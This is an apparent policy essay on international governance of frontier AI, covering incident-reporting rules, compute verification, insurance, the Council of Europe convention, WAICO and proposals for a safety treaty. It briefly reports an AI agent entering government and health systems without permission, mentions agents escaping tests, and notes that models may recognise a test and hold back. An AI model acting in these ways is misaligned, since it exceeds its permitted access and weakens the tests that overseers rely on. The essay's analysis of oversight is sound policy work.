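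The reporting deadline matters as much as the definition. California allows 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If OpenAI had discovered the break-in on the day it began and reported it on the fifteenth day, the attack would have been over for ten days, and the report would have come too late to warn other targets. The EU's code requires a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

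A shared reporting threshold would determine how many incident reports arrive. Using data from the OECD's news monitor, the World Internet Conference counted more than 7,900 AI incidents in 2024, while the AI Incident Database recorded 233. An office that received the larger number would have to read about 22 reports a day and could easily miss an important one.

One solution is to ask developers for two reports. A developer would send a short alert within 24 hours if an agent entered a system without permission or a model evaded its controls, even if nobody was hurt. It would contain only what other possible victims need to protect themselves. A full account would follow within a month, when engineers understood the cause.

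The developer will send neither if silence is cheaper. Suppose admitting an incident would cost it $20 million in lost business, and hiding it would cost the same $20 million plus a fine *F* (in millions), but only if somebody found out. If the probability of discovery is *p*, admitting the incident is cheaper on average when *p*(20 + *F*) is more than 20. Discovery would have to be about 95 percent likely with California's maximum fine of $1 million, but only about 1.3 percent likely with a fine of $1.5 billion. Protecting employees who speak up, as SB 53 does, raises *p* and costs the state almost nothing.

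Reports also have to reach the people at risk. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. SB 53 sends reports to California's emergency services office but creates no duty to warn foreign governments. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly summaries, but these could come months too late to help a hospital under attack.

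### What inspectors can see

Laws and reports depend on companies telling the truth, and rival governments won't simply assume that they do. Verification means that somebody else checks.

| | What outsiders can check now | What they can't yet check | What checking might reveal to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Chip sales, and the size and power use of large data centres | What the chips are calculating, and whether there are hidden sites | Capacity and plans for expansion |
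| Model testing | How a particular model does on a particular test | Whether it has a dangerous ability that no test brought out | Abilities of unreleased models, and ways to misuse them |
| Security | Whether hired attackers can break in, and which staff can copy the model | Whether a hostile state could break in, or already has | The weak points in the defences |

Computing is the easiest to observe because frontier training needs so much of it. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that much training would take 30,000 chips more than three months. They would use tens of megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. But an outsider can't tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Better chips and methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

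Researchers have proposed a way to check the calculations without copying the model. During training, the developer saves the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved version, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training on a sealed computer, and learn only whether the results match the developer's records. If the developer had lied about 1 percent of the intervals, checking 300 random intervals would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the lie.

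This is not yet a working inspection system. Large calculations don't repeat exactly, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences that a cheat could exploit. The method also reveals nothing about chips the developer never declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They warn that many of these technologies do not exist yet or need much more rigorous testing.

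Testing has a different limit. A test can prove that a model can help with a cyberattack, but a failed attempt may mean that the testers prompted the model poorly or that it recognised the test and held back. Inspectors can therefore verify a promise to run certain tests much more easily than a promise that a model is safe.

If inspectors found a breach, the consequences for the violator would depend on what the other parties had agreed to do. They might resume their own development, refuse to sell the violator chips, or publish the finding.

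### Customers, insurers and chip sellers

Businesses and public buyers can also make a breach expensive, provided that they can see it:

| Who acts | What they would need to see | What a breach would cost the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public buyers, such as health ministries | Test results in the languages their citizens speak | The contract |
| Insurers | Independent audits and a record of past incidents | A higher premium, or no cover |
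| Investors and lenders | Risk reports that they can sue over if false | More expensive capital |
| Chip and cloud companies, usually on a government's orders | Who the customer is and what it is training | The ability to build or run large models |

Procurement rules are the easiest to adopt. Camelli and de Mooij propose minimum standards for AI that governments buy, and these standards would also cover private contractors. Such standards work for finished products but give a ministry no influence over a model that a developer uses only internally.

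Insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect AI developers. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. A premium that just covered the expected loss would be $10 million. If stronger controls halved the chance, the developer would save $5 million a year, and the insurer would want proof that the controls were real. But nobody has enough past claims to tell whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 20. Insurers also couldn't pay for the worst catastrophes, so premiums would tend not to reflect the risks that matter most.

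Control over chips and models is the most powerful way to enforce voluntary agreements, and the easiest to misuse. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from Anthropic's most advanced models at the time. The Forum is an industry body that wants Europe to build its own AI, so it has reasons to present the order as alarming. Still, the order shows how quickly one government can cut off access, even for people who have broken no safety promise. Like the lists used to enforce money-laundering rules, such control works badly against the government that holds it.

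### What scientists and executives asked for in September

The Security Council heard several proposals on 23 September. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* made the most demanding ones. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and then safe to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and would require liability insurance. Bengio also called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He rejected the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, but he added that governments shouldn't count on them to do so.

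Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also wanted incidents to be reported and classified quickly, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, a notification system for serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

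Finlay and Bogantes Zamora had published their proposals two days earlier. They want developers to publish their safety protocols, report incidents, and release a new system only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also want the UN's scientific panel to have a formal channel into the Dialogue's negotiations before the May 2027 session.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei all wanted better incident reporting, which makes it the most promising place to start. They differed most on penalties. Bengio proposed licences and compulsory insurance, which would let a government or an insurer stop a careless developer, while Altman and Amodei concentrated on standards, information and verification.

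Companies also stand to gain from the standards they propose. OpenAI and Anthropic would save money if one set of tests satisfied every government, and they can afford tests that might ruin a smaller competitor. Verification would help Anthropic in particular, because the company says it can't adopt the most expensive safeguards alone. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business is built on open-source AI, told the Council that greater use of it would spread control more widely. The World Internet Conference's plan for a UN-centred framework criticises export controls, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, which would benefit from easier access to American technology.

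A company can still be right when it has an interest in what it proposes, but its proposal is more convincing if it would have burdened the company, as compulsory incident reports would have burdened OpenAI this year. Companies' actions while lawmakers are considering a bill are also better evidence than their speeches. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on safety and liability.

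### Rules for everyone, written in a few places

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). California's SB 53 has moved a few of these decisions from the labs to the state government. Newsom wanted the law to shape AI policy "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries it out will affect AI governance worldwide. But California and the EU together have only about 6 percent of the world's people, and nobody else can vote for the politicians who write AI rules there.

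People outside the EU may still benefit from its rules. Developers usually find it cheaper to build one version of a model than several, so a safeguard the EU requires will often protect people in Malawi too. Such safeguards work best against dangers that are the same everywhere, such as a model helping someone make a virus. They work less well against mistakes a model makes in Chichewa, because the EU's Act is concerned with risks to the EU and European regulators have little reason to ask for tests in African languages.

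Verification could create the same imbalance. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, according to Camelli and de Mooij, so almost all inspections would happen elsewhere. Countries without hubs could take part only if they supplied some of the inspectors or had a right to see the results.

Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission have signed a broader proposal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to trusted evaluation for countries in every region. They also suggest exploring an international institution that could set standards and make verification possible. When Finland published the text, Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and no Latin American country had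 signed, nor had the United States or China.

Governments that export their rules could share some control over them. The EU could invite regulators from other regions to help revise its code, and accept test results from a regional body in Africa as evidence under the Act. California could forward incident reports to any country whose people or systems were affected. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest a trust fund to pay for poorer countries' participation in UN talks and "sandboxes" in which regulators from several countries try out rules together.

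A small country could also adopt another jurisdiction's reporting rule. Malawi, for example, could pass a short law requiring any developer that offers a chatbot there to send the Malawian government the same incident reports it sends to the EU. The developer would already have written the reports, so complying would take almost no extra work and give it little reason to leave. Malawi's health ministry would then learn about a dangerous fault when European officials did, but Malawi would still have no say in which faults the developer had to report.

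## Would a binding treaty do better?

A treaty would probably do better than a voluntary agreement for a few narrow duties, such as warning other countries about a serious AI incident. A broad safety treaty could achieve more, but only with the United States and China in it, and neither has agreed to put its own developers under outside control. The two AI treaties that governments have signed so far require little of frontier developers. One, from the Council of Europe, protects human rights and democracy, and the other creates an organisation in Shanghai.

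### What the European treaty asks of governments

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention (2024) contains some definite duties alongside its general principles. Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Parties must also give people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights, and enough information to contest a decision that relied on the system. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban, though it may conclude that none does.

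Most of the monitoring is domestic. Each party chooses an independent body to oversee its compliance, and reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it can't inspect developers or penalise governments.

The treaty constrains private companies even less. In a study of the Council of Europe treaty's drafts, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova found that negotiators lowered protection, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. They discussed the contentious points in confidential sessions, so outsiders mostly can't tell which governments wanted this. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly urged member states to apply the whole treaty to companies when they ratify. Norway and the EU have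 said they will, but a party can change its declaration about companies at any time.

The Assembly also wanted to limit the exemption for national security, but the final text keeps a broad one, on the understanding that security work respects international law. The exemption could become a large gap because governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter.

The treaty's most useful provision for frontier safety is its duty to share information, which applies even to research on unreleased systems, most of which the treaty otherwise exempts. Parties must exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. An AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's records could fall under this duty. The words "as appropriate" weaken the duty, and the treaty sets no deadline for sharing.

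The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights had 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, in late October 2026, according to Overheid.nl. It needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. If all four came in December, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified. China and Russia have not signed.

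The EU's ratification probably changed little for companies. The European Commission (2025) had proposed to implement the treaty through the AI Act and other EU law, which companies had to obey anyway.

### An organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a different kind of treaty project. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting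 open-source AI.

Neither account mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors, so the agreement seems to create a body without imposing safety rules. The body could still affect safety later, since common technical standards can include safety tests.

WAICO's membership is almost the reverse of the European treaty's. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States and the EU's members stayed out. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, three of them African, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). At least 13 African countries have therefore signed the Shanghai agreement, while none has signed the European one.

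By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to a foreign ministry briefing described in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The ministry's spokesman said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying, which suggests that most of the other members had not yet ratified. He also said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South.

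| | New Delhi summit declaration | Council of Europe convention | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | None in law | Manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Official accounts list aims and functions, but no safety duties |
| Who joined | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | 38 founding members, including China, which has ratified |
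| Checking | None | National oversight bodies and reports to the other parties | Official accounts mention none |
| Leaving | A government can simply ignore it | Three to four months' notice | Official accounts give no terms |

WAICO may be more useful to poorer countries than the European treaty if it pays for skills and computing. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists closing the "AI divide" among China's aims. But an organisation based in Shanghai and sponsored mainly by China would find it awkward to publish bad results about Chinese models. This would be less of a problem if WAICO trained testers who then worked independently.

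### How a conditional safety treaty would work

Proposals for safety treaties go much further than either of these. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) draws on earlier proposals to suggest a "conditional" treaty, which would let developers train powerful models as long as the risks stay acceptable.

The treaty would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine each of these models, along with the company's information security and governance. All three matter, because a model that behaves well in tests is still dangerous if a criminal can steal it or if managers can overrule the safety team. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

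Computation is a convenient trigger because regulators can measure it and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. But there is little agreement on where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues compare the thresholds in treaty proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager's group and by the campaign group PauseAI, and in European and American rules. The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

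| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10^23 | Bilge | 100 |
| 10^24 | Trager's group | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | PauseAI and the EU AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | A Biden executive order, since revoked | 100,000 |

At the lowest threshold, inspectors would have to worry about a single chip in a university office. At the highest, they could concentrate on a few very large data centres, but would miss any dangerous model that needed less computation. That risk grows every year as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in two years and fall below a threshold of 10^25.

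The audits are harder to get right than the threshold. The UK's institute has said that current tests can't certify that a system is safe, so someone has to decide what happens when the results are inconclusive, as they were for Anthropic's models. Scholefield and colleagues set out two answers. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they step in, and wants tests strong enough to provide it. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe. A developer with inconclusive results would carry on under the first rule and stop under the second. While tests remain this immature, the choice between these rules would probably affect more models than a small change in the threshold.

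The institutes would also have to change. The existing network has no right to access any model, and China doesn't belong to it. The American member's tasks include resisting foreign regulation that burdens American companies. A network that could halt development in California or Hangzhou would be an almost entirely new institution.

### A ban, or a treaty in stages

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, track AI chips, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The restrictions would last until development could continue safely. The institute's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

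The ban has one practical advantage over the conditional treaty, because inspectors only need to establish how much computation a developer used, not judge whether a particular model is safe. But the parties would have to give up much more. Developers were already training models above that limit in 2023, so the leading companies would have to stop work that earns them a great deal of money. Hidden chips would also become more valuable to anyone who cheated, since everyone else would have stopped advancing.

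Governments could instead start with a framework convention, which sets general aims, regular meetings and a way to add rules. They would then negotiate protocols with specific duties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The 1985 ozone convention, for example, contained no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them 30 months later. The climate process took longer. Governments adopted the convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol.

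This approach attracts more states but leaves the hard negotiation for later. Stoyanova reports that the Council of Europe's preparatory study proposed a framework convention as one option and listed three advantages: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that could obstruct innovation. The convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so its parties could add a protocol on frontier models. First, though, the convention would have to enter into force, and more of the countries where developers build those models would have to join.

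### What legal force would add

The strongest argument for a treaty is that it can outlast the government that signed it, whereas few governments have kept a voluntary AI commitment through even one election. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023, under its fifth president since ratification. It missed its deadlines by years, but international inspectors observed the destruction through to the end.

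Legal force alone doesn't explain the success of the chemical weapons treaty. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, whereas frontier AI is gaining value quickly. American presidents have also left treaties that they thought no longer served the country, such as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. A treaty makes leaving more visible and somewhat harder, which helps more when a new government is indifferent to the agreement than when it is determined to get out.

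Treaties can also provide steadier funding. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons owe it a yearly contribution, so it doesn't have to keep asking donors to pay its inspectors. The UN's record arrears show that governments sometimes don't pay what they owe. But unlike a lapsed donation, an unpaid contribution is a debt that others can press a government to pay.

The argument about equal standing is more mixed. Any party to the Council of Europe's treaty can block an amendment, so Uruguay would have the same veto as the United States if both ratified. But a country outside the Council that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation, after the treaty is in force and with the unanimous consent of the parties, so San Marino could keep Malawi out if it ratified. To be inclusive, an AI treaty would have to be open to every state from the start.

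### Delay, refusal and early exit

Treaties are often slow. The Council of Europe ordered a study of an AI treaty in 2019, and its treaty is still not in force. WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, partly because it imposes few duties and so was easy to sign. Demanding treaties can also be quick if the main powers want them. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish the treaty banning most nuclear tests, and it was in force by October. But they had already been talking for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders.

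A more serious objection is that the leading powers may refuse to join. The United States normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the current administration rejects global governance of AI altogether. Other countries could go ahead without the United States and China, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which has been in force since 2021. A ban on dangerous AI that covered only countries with no frontier developers would have the same weakness. Those countries could still use a treaty for other purposes, such as paying for joint testing or agreeing on what they, as customers, should demand of developers.

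Fixing rules too early is a real danger when the rules are numerical. An amendment to the Council of Europe's treaty takes effect only once every party has accepted it. If all 21 signatories became parties and each had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a change within a year, the chance that all would accept it in that time would be only about one in three. Drafters can avoid this problem by putting the duty in the treaty and leaving the number to a body that meets often, or by letting a large majority decide, as the Montreal Protocol does for its phase-out schedule. Miotti and Wasil would review their threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest reviews might be needed every couple of months.

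Easy withdrawal matters more for AI than for most subjects. A party can leave the European treaty with three to four months' notice, about as long as METR's measure of AI ability now takes to double. A government could prepare in secret, give notice, and be well ahead before its duties ended. But the other parties would at least be warned, and a non-binding agreement need not require any notice. A safety treaty could require a longer notice period and let inspectors keep their access throughout.

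The last objection is that treaties could divide the world into rival blocs, and the two that already exist suggest this may happen. The World Internet Conference plan, which a Chinese and a British-based researcher led jointly, warns that AI governance is fragmenting. Two organisations with different technical standards would make this worse, since a developer might have to pass one set of tests for Europe and another for WAICO's members. António Guterres attended the Shanghai ceremony and said that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But joining both organisations wouldn't give a small country much influence if the powers in one ignored the other.

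However, treaties aren't the main cause of the division, since the voluntary network of safety institutes has no Chinese member either. Georgia has signed both treaties, so joining one doesn't rule out joining the other. Having more countries sign both and agree to accept each other's test results would do more to prevent a split than keeping everything voluntary.

### Which duties should bind?

Governments could make a few duties binding and leave the rest voluntary, rather than choosing between a comprehensive treaty and no treaty. A duty is a good candidate if somebody would gain by ignoring a voluntary version, outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing a breach, and new technology won't soon make it obsolete. The leading powers must also be able to accept it without giving up their secrets or competitive position.

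| Possible duty | Best form for now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn affected countries about a serious incident | Binding | Silence is tempting, and victims may discover the truth |
| Make developers report incidents to their own government | Binding | A government can't pass on what it doesn't know |
| Pay a fixed sum for testing in poorer countries over ten years | Binding on the donors | Anyone can check the payments, and testers need steady salaries |
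| Let an independent body test a model before release | National law first | Outsiders can check it, but governments guard access to their developers |
| Use common test methods and reporting forms | Voluntary | Everyone gains from a shared method, and experts must revise it often |
| Stay below a computing threshold, or pause | Voluntary until inspection improves | Hidden training is hard to detect, and the leading powers refuse |

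A duty to warn other countries has an encouraging precedent. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify other countries if a nuclear accident may affect them. It entered into force that October, and the Soviet Union joined before the end of the year. The convention was narrow enough for Cold War rivals to accept. It left out accidents with nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers said they would report voluntarily.

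The convention has not ended secrecy. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive isotope, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source and faced no penalty. Secrecy would be a harder problem for an AI warning treaty, because an intrusion by an AI agent leaves no radioactive cloud for neighbours to measure. Victims might see the damage without knowing whose model caused it. The treaty would therefore need the second duty in the table, with fines in national law for a developer that hides an incident. Europe and California already have reporting rules to build on.

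A binding duty to report every serious incident could also lead officials to argue that an incident wasn't serious, or to avoid asking a developer too many questions. Clear categories would help, such as any case in which an AI agent enters another country's government, hospital or power systems without permission. A treaty limited to such cases would require countries to reveal little about how a model works and wouldn't slow anyone's research.

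The United States and China have already agreed to a channel for incidents, so the idea is acceptable to both. A binding version would have to name the officials, the categories of incident and the deadline for reporting. An American president might be able to avoid a Senate vote by making it an executive agreement, but the next president could then cancel it more easily. If the two governments refused to be bound, other countries could still start without them, and would have reason to, because an AI agent that escapes in France can do harm in Senegal. But they would lack the most important source of warnings until the United States and China joined.

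Senegal would gain more from such a treaty than from a seat at another summit. It would have a legal right to a warning, even though it has no frontier developer and little to offer in exchange. To act on the warning, it would also need someone able to disconnect the affected system at any hour, so the duty to pay belongs in the same small group of binding rules.
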